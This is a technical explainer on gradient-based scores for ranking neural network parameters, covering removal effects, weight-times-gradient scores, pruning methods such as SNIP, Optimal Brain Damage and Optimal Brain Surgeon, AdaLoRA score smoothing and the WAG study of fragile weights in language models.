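# Gradient-based scores for ranking neural network parameters: what they measure and when they mislead

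## What does it mean for one parameter to matter more than another?

Gradient-based importance scores are quick estimates of how much each part of a trained neural network contributes to its output. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, from a few thousand in the digit recognisers of the late 1980s to billions in a present-day language model. The direct way to test whether one part matters is to delete it and measure how much worse the network performs. Doing this for every part of a large network takes too long, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients, which training already produces.

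The best-known use is pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting the parts that contribute least. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) removed 30% of the parameters of an image classifier, ResNet-101, and lost 0.02% in accuracy. Scores can also pick out the neurons worth adjusting in fine-tuning, which adapts a trained network to a new task, when resources are limited. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) scores neurons by how much the network's error would change without them. Importance measures also help to find where a language model stores a fact, which Li and Janson (2024) tried, among other applications, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Researchers also use them to reverse-engineer a network by splitting it into mechanisms, small sets of parts that each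 do one recognisable job.

### Parameters, loss and gradients

Each neuron in a simple network takes the outputs of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and applies a fixed function σ to the total:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The neuron's output a, called its activation, depends on the input. A component is any part that one can score and remove: a single weight, a neuron with all its weights, a whole layer, or, in a language model, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text.

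The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over a set of examples. If the network outputs 0.8 where the right answer is 1, the squared-error loss for that example is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Training lowers the loss in small steps, using the gradient to decide which way to move each parameter. The gradient has one entry per parameter. For a weight w, the entry ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L changes as w changes and all other parameters stay fixed. If the entry is 3, raising w by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. Raising w by 1 may not raise the loss by 3, because the slope may change along the way.

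Backpropagation computes the gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the network on an example and stores every activation. The backward pass works from the loss towards the input, using the chain rule at each layer to find how strongly the loss depends on each neuron's weighted sum, which is called the neuron's error signal. *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, shows that the gradient entry for a weight is the activation that enters the weight times the error signal of the neuron the weight leads to. The two passes therefore provide the entry for every weight. The same procedure works if the loss is replaced by any smooth enough output or performance measure f, such as the score a language model gives to a particular next word.

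### Removal effects

The removal effect of a component is the change in f when the component alone goes to zero:

removal effect = f(w) − f(w with the component set to zero)

Here w stands for all the trained parameters. Those outside the component keep their trained values, and the network is not retrained. Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defines the relevance of a unit as the error without it minus the error with it. Le Cun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* defines the saliency of a parameter as the change in the training objective when it is deleted, meaning set to zero and frozen there. Sign conventions vary between papers. The removal effect of a useful component is positive if f is accuracy and negative if f is a loss, since removing the component raises the loss. Molchanov and colleagues square the difference, which discards the sign.

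The size of a weight is a poor substitute for this quantity. Mozer and Smolensky give several reasons: the effects of a unit's large outgoing weights may cancel, the neurons they feed may already be in the flat part of σ, or the unit may hardly vary, in which case a bias could replace it. They trained a small network on four inputs, of which input A predicted the output perfectly and input C only weakly, with a correlation of 0.2. The connection strengths were 3.15 for A and 0.83 for C, roughly in line with the correlations. C's connection strength was therefore about a quarter of A's, but removing C raised the error by only 0.06, compared with 5.36 for removing A.

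When we set several components to zero at once, the same difference is their joint removal effect. It may not equal the sum of the single effects, and the three toy functions in the table show how much the two can differ. There, min(1, x) means the smaller of 1 and x.

| Toy function | f | Trained weights | f at the trained weights | Effect of removing one weight | Joint effect of removing both |
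|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | w₁·w₂ | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 for w₁, 1 for w₂ | 1 |
| Backup | min(1, w₁ + w₂) | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 for w₁, 0 for w₂ | 1 |
| Saturation | min(1, w) | w = 2 | 1 | 1 | (only one weight) |

In the series function, removing either weight loses the whole output, so the single effects add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. In the backup function, either weight suffices on its own, so both single effects are 0, but deleting every weight with a removal effect of 0 would delete both and lose the whole output. The weights in both functions interact, meaning that the removal effect of w₁ depends on whether w₂ is present. Once w₂ is gone, removing w₁ lowers the output by 0 in the series function and by 1 in the backup function, the reverse of the table's values for removing w₁ alone. The saturation function has only one weight, and it is difficult for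 a different reason, which is that its output is flat around the trained value. As w falls from 2 to 1, f does not change, and it starts to drop only when w goes below 1.

### What one has to fix before "important" means anything

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on self-repair in language models, treats the damage caused by removing part of a network as a reasonable definition of that part's importance. The definition is reasonable, but it leaves many choices open, and each can change the ranking.

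A parameter's importance depends first on the measure f. When Le Cun and colleagues removed the second-to-last layer from a digit-recognition network, the squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new data, but the share of test digits that the network misclassified fell. The layer was therefore very important by the first measure, fairly important by the second and slightly harmful by the third. One must also decide whether harmful components count as important. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, point out that taking absolute values or squares changes the aim of pruning. Pruning with a signed score aims for the lowest loss after deletion, while pruning with an absolute score aims to change the loss as little as possible in either direction.

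The data matter just as much, since f is always an average over some set of inputs. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, scored the parameters of an image classifier on pictures from a single class and pruned accordingly. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, fell to zero for that class and stayed at about 0.60 over the whole dataset. Such a ranking seems to be more selective when the components are small, since a large block can be important for one task simply because it is important for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two fast attribution methods to find the most important components of five language models on each of six tasks, and then set them to zero. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons that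 alternate with attention), zeroing a task's own top components reduced its accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's, or 5.4 points more with the second method. When the components were individual neurons, zeroing a task's own reduced its accuracy far more than zeroing another task's.

How much a component appears to matter also depends on the value that replaces it. For a single weight, zero is the natural choice because it has the same effect as removing the connection. The choice is less obvious for an activation. If a neuron outputs 5 on every input, setting it to zero shifts everything downstream and may severely degrade the output, while setting it to its average changes nothing. Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. What they call spoofing is the harm from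 the replacement itself, which can make the rest of the network compute as if it had received a different input, or one unlike any in training.

Li and Janson measured both kinds in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For each head and MLP block, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. For the median component, this damage was 11.1% of the damage from zero and 33.0% of the damage from the component's average, so most of the damage from zeroing on this task was spoofing. The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. As a reference, they used the ranking obtained by replacing each component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with other names. The ranking by zeroing had a rank correlation of 0.590 with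 this reference, where 1 means identical order, and the ranking by best constant had 0.907.

None of the simple replacements does the least damage in every case. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero significantly less damaging than the average in convolutional networks (the standard design for images) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this in general. Which replacement did less damage varied with the layer, the activation function, the regularization during training (extra constraints that discourage overfitting) and the order in which the neurons were replaced.

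Finally, components can be removed alone or together. In real networks, the effect of removing several together falls somewhere between what the toy functions show and a simple sum of the individual effects. Le Cun and colleagues deleted parameters from a network with 2,578 of them and compared the rise in the loss with the sum of their estimates for each parameter alone. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the network, and then diverged, partly because interactions between the deleted parameters had a growing effect. When they retrained the network after the deletions, its performance stayed almost the same with 60% of the parameters gone. A removal effect therefore describes how the trained network uses a part, but not whether another network could work without it.

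### Parameters, activations and inputs

Much of this evidence comes from removing activations, and even more work has been done on scoring inputs, to find which pixels or words led to an output. Payne and colleagues distinguish input attributions, which score each pixel or other input dimension, from intermediate feature attributions, which score the activations inside the network, and parameter attributions, which score the weights and biases. They object to earlier methods that score a neuron by pooling the attributions of the features passing through it, because these methods follow a path through possible inputs and never vary the parameters.

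Setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect downstream as setting its activation to zero, so a result about removing whole neurons or heads is also a result about removing a group of parameters. Persand and colleagues note that most published scores for channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, use either the weights or the outputs. The equivalence doesn't hold for a single weight, because it is only one of a neuron's many connections and an activation score doesn't distinguish between them.

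### The cost of measuring it directly

Measuring the effect of removing each of n components separately takes n + 1 forward passes per example, one for the intact network and one for each removal. Le Cun and colleagues thought this prohibitively laborious for networks of a few thousand parameters. Computers have improved since, and the direct test is now feasible for coarse components. The models in Li and Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks. But they also have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, and billions of weights.

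Measuring all joint effects becomes infeasible much sooner, because n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Molchanov and colleagues tried every combination in the first layer of a small image network, where 16 filters make 65,536 subsets. For small numbers of deletions, the best combination was not significantly better than the one found by greedy search, which deletes the filter whose removal does the least damage, measures the remaining filters again and repeats. This supports greedy search, but only in one layer of one small network. With 234 components, there are about 3 × 10⁷⁰ subsets, too many to check.

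Backpropagation computes the gradient for all n parameters in one forward and one backward pass, so the number of passes does not grow with n. The *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* chapter puts the total computation at roughly that of two forward passes. A simpler method is to nudge each parameter slightly and rerun the network, but this takes n + 1 evaluations, no fewer than removal. The chapter counts a million and one forward passes for a network with a million weights. The nudging method is also inexact, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains, since a small nudge magnifies rounding error and a large one no longer measures the local slope. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, reports that computing the full gradient takes less than 6 times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically 2 to 3 times, however many parameters there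 are. Mathematicians call this general result the cheap gradient principle. Backpropagation does need more memory, because the backward pass uses stored intermediate values.

The gradient takes about as much compute as a few forward passes and gives n slopes at the trained weights, one for each parameter. A removal effect, however, is the result of moving a weight all the way to zero. Two scores use gradients to estimate removal effects: the first-order score multiplies each weight by its gradient, and the integrated score averages the gradient along a path from a baseline.

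## What does multiplying a weight by its gradient measure?

The first-order score of a weight w_i is w_i ∂f/∂w_i. It estimates how much f would fall if the weight were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant as the weight changes. For example, removing a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 3 would lower f by an estimated 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The assumption comes from cutting short a Taylor expansion, a formula that reconstructs a function around one point from its derivatives there. If w_i moves to zero and all other parameters stay fixed,

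f(w with w_i = 0) = f(w) − w_i ∂f/∂w_i + ½ w_i² ∂²f/∂w_i² − …

and therefore

removal effect = w_i ∂f/∂w_i − ½ w_i² ∂²f/∂w_i² + …

The score keeps the first term on the right and drops the rest, starting with the curvature term, which contains the second derivative. If f is linear in w_i, the dropped terms are all zero and the score is exact. Otherwise the error can be large, even in a network with a single weight. Suppose the network's output is w, the target is 1, and training has reached w = 0.8. The squared-error loss is 0.04, its gradient is −0.4 and the score is −0.32. Setting w to zero raises the loss from 0.04 to 1, so the true removal effect is −0.96, which is three times the estimate, and the curvature term accounts for the whole difference.

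Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HESSO*, prove that the bound on this error grows with the square of the size of the removed weights, provided that the derivatives of f are bounded. The estimate is therefore safest for small weights and small groups. Their own pruning method made mistakes with larger ones. In a network that enlarges images, it scored the second-to-last convolutional layer as redundant, but the network could not produce reasonable images without that layer, and further training did not repair the damage. Pruning Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, often caused a similar collapse. Ko and colleagues attribute these failures to the approximation error, but their method by default gives equal weight to several scores, so the first-order score may not be the only cause. When they measured the scores repeatedly while shrinking the candidate weights towards zero,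 the method kept the layer that the image network needed.

### The same score from a gate

A different derivation leads to the same formula. Mozer and Smolensky imagined multiplying each unit's output by a coefficient α. The unit works normally when α = 1 and has no influence on the rest of the network when α = 0, so they used the slope of the error at α = 1 to estimate the effect of removing the unit. Because α always stays at 1, they didn't have to add any parameters to the network. They remarked that the procedure would work equally well for single connections, and that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a similar method for those.

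For a single weight, replace w_i by c_i w_i, where c_i is the gate. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to c_i is w_i times the gradient with respect to the product c_i w_i. At c_i = 1 the product is the weight itself, so

∂f/∂c_i = w_i ∂f/∂w_i

which is the first-order score. The gate makes its meaning easier to see. An ordinary gradient is the rate of change when one adds a small amount to the weight, while the score is the rate of change when one scales the weight by a small percentage. If the score is 0.3, making the weight 1% larger raises f by about 0.003, whether the weight is 0.01 or 10.

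In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) put such a gate on every connection of a network. They let the gates vary continuously instead of closing them one at a time, so they could compute all the slopes with a single run of backpropagation. They scored each connection by the absolute value of its slope divided by the sum of all the absolute values, and kept the connections with the highest scores. The division doesn't change the order, so the ranking is by |w_i ∂L/∂w_i|, the form given in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022).

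SNIP is unusual because it prunes before training, on randomly initialised weights, using as few as 100 images. Its score therefore can't measure what a trained network would lose without a given connection. Lee and colleagues argue that training can make use of a connection that strongly affects the loss in either direction. They also warn that the initial weights must be a sensible size, because large ones push neurons into the flat part of their activation function, where gradients carry little information.

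A gate can also scale the output of a whole neuron. Multiplying that output by α has the same effect as multiplying all of the neuron's outgoing weights by α, so the gradient with respect to the neuron's gate is the sum of the first-order scores of those weights.

### Why neither factor is enough

The series function f = w₁·w₂ shows how ranking by magnitude or gradient alone can fail. Let w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The output is still 1, and removing either weight still changes it by 1. By magnitude, however, w₁ is a hundred times more important than w₂. The gradient is 0.1 for w₁ and 10 for w₂, so ranking by gradient makes the opposite error. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 1 for both, which matches the effect of removing them.

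Real networks allow the same kind of rescaling. Many use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the output of such a network. The magnitude and gradient of each rescaled parameter change tenfold in opposite directions, so their product stays the same. Lee and colleagues object to magnitude for a related reason, that normalization layers affect the scale of the weights and so distort the comparison.

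Molchanov and colleagues (2019) compared the scores with the measured effects of removing filters from three image classifiers. The table gives the rank correlation across all layers between each of three scores and the measured effects.

| Network | First-order score of a gate after batch normalization | First-order score of the filter's weights | Weight magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.874 | 0.587 |
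| VGG11-BN | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.817 | 0.300 |

The first-order scores clearly perform better, but the test ranked filters, which are blocks of many weights, so it provides little evidence about single weights. Part of the advantage also comes from comparing layers with each other. When Molchanov and colleagues computed the correlation within each layer of ResNet-101 and averaged the results, the three values were 0.870, 0.740 and 0.651, so the gap between the scores was much smaller.

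The position of the gate can matter as much as the choice of score. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, the correlation for the first convolution of each block was 0.955 with the gate after the batch normalization layer and 0.275 with the gate before it. This is probably because batch normalization rescales each channel to a standard range, so it largely undoes a small change in a gate placed before it. That makes the slope tiny, but batch normalization can't undo closing the gate completely.

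### Loss or output, sign and averaging

Two rankings by weight times gradient can differ because they use different functions f. When f is the loss, the chain rule makes the gradient a product of the slope of the loss with respect to the output and the slope of the output with respect to the weight. For squared error, the first factor is proportional to the remaining error, so every weight scores close to zero on an example that the network already gets right. In the network with one weight, suppose training continues to w = 0.99. The squared-error score shrinks to about −0.02, although removing the weight still raises the loss by almost 1. If f is the output itself, the score is 0.99, which is exactly how much the output falls when the weight is removed.

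Mozer and Smolensky found that this can reverse a ranking. They trained a network with two hidden units to switch its output on if inputs A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. One unit learned the rule about A and B, which accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and the other learned the exception. With the absolute error, the rule unit had an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With the squared error, the values were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked slightly higher. The network always learned the exception last, so most of the remaining error was on that one input, which dominated the squared-error scores. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained with the squared error but ran a separate backward pass with the absolute error to compute relevance.

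The sign is another choice, and it becomes important as soon as one averages over examples. Suppose three weights have the following scores on two examples, with the loss as f:

| Weight | Example 1 | Example 2 | Mean | Mean absolute value | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | +1.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 |

Taking the absolute value of the mean ranks A last, while averaging absolute values ranks A first. Averaging squares ranks C first, because squaring increases the influence of a few very large scores.

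By this estimate, removing weight A would lower the loss by 1 on the first example and raise it by 1 on the second, so the signed mean is zero. Zero is the right estimate of the change in the average loss, but it is a poor guide to whether the network uses the weight, since both examples depend on it strongly. Taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't help, because the two values have already cancelled.

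Averaging absolute values takes more work because it requires a separate gradient for each example, and backpropagation on a batch normally returns only the average gradient. A common compromise is to compute the average gradient of each small batch, take its absolute value or square, and then average over batches. The scores then depend on the batch size, because positive and negative contributions cancel more completely in a large batch.

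The same question arises when one combines the weights of a filter into a single score. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) compared the square of the summed scores with the sum of the squared scores. For two weights scoring +1 and −1, these are 0 and 2. The square of the sum follows directly from the Taylor expansion for removing both weights at once, but its correlation with measured importance was very low when the set of weights was large. They therefore summed the squares for filters and used the square of the sum only with gates. For a gate placed after batch normalization, the sum has only two terms, one for the channel's scale and one for its shift.

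Persand and colleagues combined different inputs, formulas, ways of summing and ways of scaling into 396 scores for pruning channels and tested them on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Scores that use gradients usually did better than scores that use only weights, but the method of summing and scaling also had a large effect. Each network had a different best score, and nobody had published any of these before. A good result for one version of weight times gradient is therefore weak evidence that another version will work well.

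### What is left at a trained optimum

Training is meant to reach a point where the mean gradient of the loss is zero for every weight. At that point, the signed first-order score is also zero for every weight, however important the weight is. Le Cun and colleagues' *Optimal Brain Damage* therefore drops the first-order term and ranks parameters by the curvature term. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) remarks that using the first-order term seems odd given this argument.

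Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, answered it by changing the order of averaging. They scored feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional filter produces, using activation times gradient in place of weight times gradient. Call this product y. Its average over the examples tends to zero as training converges, but its value on a single example generally does not. If y follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

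mean of |y| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

so averaging absolute values preserves a signal that the signed average loses. In their method, the products are summed over the positions in a feature map first, and positive and negative values can still cancel there. The absolute value comes next, and the average over examples last.

This makes the score usable again but changes its meaning. At an optimum, the mean absolute score measures how sensitive the loss on individual examples is to the component, in either direction, rather than estimating the change in the average loss. The 2019 paper gives a statistical interpretation of the squared version. If the loss is a log-likelihood, the mean squared score of a gate is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to small changes in its parameters.

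The case for using this quantity is mostly empirical. Molchanov and colleagues report that absolute differences gave better accuracy after pruning than signed ones, and that their implementation of *Optimal Brain Damage* took 30 times as long to compute its scores. They reduced the computation of a hand-gesture recogniser from over 37 billion operations per input to 3 billion, while accuracy fell by 2.6%. But the criterion works poorly on some newer designs. In the 2019 paper, its rank correlation with measured removal effects across all layers was 0.968 for VGG11-BN, but only 0.287 for ResNet-101 and 0.472 for DenseNet-201, which both have connections that skip layers.

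### Smoothing noisy scores

Scores computed during training also fluctuate, because each comes from a small random batch and the weights keep changing. Mozer and Smolensky noticed that their gate gradients fluctuated strongly, so they used a running average equal to 0.8 times the previous estimate plus 0.2 times the new gradient.

*AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a more elaborate version of this score to fine-tune language models. It builds on LoRA, which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. AdaLoRA builds each correction from several pieces, each made of two vectors and a number that scales them. During training, it sets the scaling numbers of the lowest-scoring pieces to zero but keeps their vectors, so a piece dropped by mistake can return.

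The score of each trainable number starts as I = |w ∂L/∂w| on the current batch. AdaLoRA then maintains two running averages, following a method from 2022:

Ī(t) = β₁ Ī(t−1) + (1 − β₁) I(t)

U(t) = β₂ U(t−1) + (1 − β₂) |I(t) − Ī(t)|

Here t counts training steps, and β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, set how slowly the averages change. Ī is the smoothed score, and U measures how much the raw score fluctuates around it. The final score is their product, Ī·U. To score a piece, AdaLoRA adds the score of its scaling number to the average score in each of its two vectors. It uses averages so that vectors with more entries don't score higher for that reason alone. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that Ī·U generally worked better than either the unsmoothed score or the size of the scaling numbers.

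Other methods also smooth the scores. IncreLoRA, described in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), adds pieces where the scores are high instead of removing them where they are low. Methods agree less on how to use the fluctuation term. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) divides the smoothed score by it instead of multiplying, and treats the result as a signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose two parameters both have a smoothed score of 1, but one fluctuates by 0.5 and the other by 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.5 and 0.1, which ranks the unsteady parameter higher, while dividing gives 2 and 10, which ranks the steady one higher. Either rule can be justified, because an unsteady score may belong to a parameter that is still learning something useful or may be noise, but the two rules can't both be measuring importance in the same sense.

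### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, apply the score to single weights in present-day language models. Their score, WAG, is the first-order score of the loss with a minus sign:

WAG_i = −w_i ∂L/∂w_i

Multiplying a weight by its gradient gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's magnitude. If u_i = log|w_i|, a small step in u_i changes the weight by a fixed percentage, and the chain rule gives ∂L/∂u_i = w_i ∂L/∂w_i. If each weight changes by a small fraction ε_i, the loss changes by −Σ ε_i WAG_i, plus an error that grows with the square of the changes. Among fractional changes of a given overall size, the loss rises fastest when ε_i is proportional to w_i ∂L/∂w_i, which equals −WAG_i. The gate derivation is equivalent, with ε_i as the change in the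 gate.

Datta and colleagues ranked all the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. They then masked the weights with the highest WAG, the lowest WAG or the largest absolute WAG, and tested the models on two sets of programming tasks, a set of school mathematics problems and a test of common sense. For comparison, they masked the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by magnitude alone.

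With about 1,500 weights masked, or 0.5 per million, LLaMA3.2-3B's scores fell close to zero on most of the datasets. The other two models also collapsed or began to collapse by 2 per million. Masking the same number of weights chosen by gradient or magnitude did far less damage and caused no consistent collapse. In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked to split $20 between Greg and his three younger siblings. With the 8,000 weights of largest absolute WAG masked, it repeated the word "Greg" endlessly. With the lowest-WAG weights masked, it wrote fluently but left Greg out and divided by three. All six versions masked by gradient or magnitude gave the correct answer, $5.

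These results show that the product can find fragile weights that neither factor finds alone. The theorem doesn't explain the results, because it covers small relative changes, whereas masking changes thousands of weights at once, each by 100%. In logarithmic coordinates, setting a weight to zero is an infinitely large change. The formula also gets the direction wrong for some of the masked weights. With ε_i = −1, the predicted change in the loss is the sum of the masked WAG values, so masking the lowest, which are negative, should have improved the models. Instead, masking them wrecked the models too. In this experiment, a large score indicated that a weight was sensitive, but it didn't correctly estimate the effect of removing it.

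Two details of the set-up also limit the conclusion. Datta and colleagues computed the gradients on each task's evaluation set and measured performance on what they call a held-out evaluation set. It is unclear whether the two sets overlap. If they do, the weights were ranked using test examples. Most of the selected weights also lay in the last layers, and no control test masked other weights in the same layers. Position alone seems unlikely to explain the collapse, since the largest number taken from any one layer was 6,665 out of 224 million, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of masking those particular weights.

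The mean absolute WAG was highest in the early to middle layers, but the most extreme single values were mainly in the last layers. Looking for the most important weights can therefore lead to different parts of the model than looking for the most important layers. The signed mean was close to zero in every layer because positive and negative scores balanced.

Datta and colleagues also used the scores to choose layers for several practical tasks, with modest gains. In one, they distributed a fixed number of extra modules across the layers of LLaMA3.2-3B. Ranking layers by lowest WAG gave an average accuracy of 61.9%, the best fixed pattern gave 60.8%, and ranking by absolute WAG gave 60.3%. On Gemma3-12B, ranking by absolute WAG did best of the three.

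Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, is closer to the theorem's setting, because rounding usually changes a weight by much less than 100%. Datta and colleagues kept the 5% or 10% of weight groups with the highest mean absolute WAG at 16 bits and reduced the rest to 4. LLaMA3.2-3B then solved an average of 35.2% on programming tasks. Choosing the groups by magnitude gave 29.7%, choosing at random gave 29.2%, and using a second-order score gave 34.8%. For Gemma3-12B, the four results ranged from 52.3% to 53.3%, a spread smaller than the standard error of the WAG result.

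## Do first-order scores ignore interactions between parameters?

*IGU-LoRA* argues that first-order scores of the form |w ∂L/∂w| "evaluate weights independently" and so miss the joint effect of a group of parameters. It gives the example of LoRA, whose parameters act only in combination. This objection is one of its reasons for using an integrated score instead.

First-order scores ignore only some interactions between parameters. A weight's gradient depends on all the other weights in the network, so its score reflects how it works with them. But the scores leave out how removing one weight changes the effect of removing another.

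### What the expansion keeps and drops

The Taylor expansion for a single weight extends to any set S of weights that go to zero together. Write g_i for the gradient ∂f/∂w_i, and H_ij for the second derivative ∂²f/∂w_i∂w_j, which is the rate at which the gradient of w_i changes as w_j changes. The square table of all the H_ij is called the Hessian. Then

joint removal effect = Σ w_i g_i − ½ ΣΣ w_i H_ij w_j + …

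where the sums run over the weights in S and the dots stand for terms with third and higher derivatives. The single sum adds up the first-order scores. In the double sum, the terms with i = j are each weight's own curvature, which also appears when the weight is removed alone. The terms with i ≠ j are cross terms. Each pair appears twice, so it contributes −w_i H_ij w_j in total.

Cross terms exist only between weights that are both in S. A retained weight doesn't change, so it has no term, but it helps determine g_i. For example, in the series function w₁·w₂, the gradient with respect to w₁ is w₂. If w₂ were zero, the score of w₁ would also be zero, which is correct because removing w₁ would then change nothing. The score of w₁ therefore fully reflects its interaction with w₂ as long as w₂ is retained.

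The same holds in LoRA. In AdaLoRA, a piece with scaling number λ and vectors p and q adds λ p_k q_j to the weight in row k and column j. Setting λ to zero removes the whole piece, so the first-order score of λ estimates the joint contribution of λ, p and q. By the chain rule, the signed scores of the entries of p add up to the same number, and so do those of q. Adding the score of λ to both sums would therefore count the piece three times. AdaLoRA breaks this equality by taking absolute values before it averages, so *IGU-LoRA*'s objection applies more to the way the scores are combined than to the gradient itself.

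Cross terms matter more as more weights are deleted, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of weights. Deleting 10 weights involves 45 pairs, and deleting 800 involves 319,600. This helps explain why Le Cun and colleagues could predict the loss by adding up the estimates for individual weights only up to about 800 deletions. They also attributed the error beyond that point to third- and higher-order derivatives, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

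Cross terms matter much less if the weights only change slightly. Shrinking every weight in S by 1% instead of 100% makes the sum of first-order scores 100 times smaller and the cross terms 10,000 times smaller. The theorem of Datta and colleagues can therefore add up scores without cross terms, since it covers only small relative changes. (They also use the word "interaction", but for the product of a weight and its own gradient, not for a relation between two weights.)

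*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that removing only a few weights limits how many weights move but doesn't guarantee that the higher-order terms are small. A small set of deletions helps most when the directions of high curvature are spread over many weights and don't coincide with the weights being pruned.

### The toy functions again

The table compares estimates with true effects for the three toy functions and a smooth version of the backup function, w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂. All weights are 1, except in the saturation function, where w = 2.

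| Toy function | First-order scores | True single effects | Sum of scores | Estimate with second derivatives | True effect of removing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series, w₁·w₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup, min(1, w₁ + w₂) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smooth backup, w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturation, min(1, w) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the series and backup functions, each score gives the exact effect of removing its weight alone. The sum of the scores is too high an estimate of the effect of removing both weights in the series function, and too low in the backup function.

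The cross term corrects the estimate for the series function, where H₁₂ = 1, so the estimate becomes 2 − 1 = 1. It also corrects the estimate for the smooth backup function, where H₁₂ = −1. It doesn't help with the original backup function, because the weights there add up to 2, well above the point where the output starts to fall, so every derivative at the trained weights is zero. Second derivatives can reveal a backup only if the function is curved at the trained weights.

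The saturation function fails for the same reason. Its score is wrong even for a single removal, and interactions can't be the cause because the function has only one weight. *IGU-LoRA* lists saturation as a separate objection, and it needs a different remedy from interactions.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

The obvious remedy is to compute the missing terms. Le Cun and colleagues considered this for their network of about 2,600 parameters, but its Hessian had 6.5 million entries and was very hard to compute. They made three simplifications in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They assumed that training had converged, so the gradient was zero, and they ignored derivatives above the second. They also ignored the cross terms, which amounts to assuming that the effect of several deletions is the sum of the single effects. This leaves an estimated rise in the loss of

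½ H_ii w_i²

for each parameter. A backward pass that carries second derivatives from layer to layer computes all the H_ii at about the cost of a gradient.

*Optimal Brain Damage* corrects for a weight's own curvature but, like the first-order score, ignores interactions between parameters. In the network whose output is its single weight w, with loss (1 − w)², the first-order score is zero once training reaches w = 1. The second derivative is 2, so the method estimates that deleting the weight raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which is exactly right. In the digit-recognition network, deleting parameters by this estimate raised the loss much less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it so much that the curve didn't fit on the same chart. Persand and colleagues also found second-order scores of activations very effective for pruning channels.

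Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian and called their method Optimal Brain Surgeon. When it deletes a weight w_q, it also adjusts all the remaining weights to repair as much of the damage as possible. After the best adjustment, the estimated rise in the loss is

w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the entry for w_q on the diagonal of the inverse Hessian. If all the cross entries are zero, the formula reduces to the one in *Optimal Brain Damage*.

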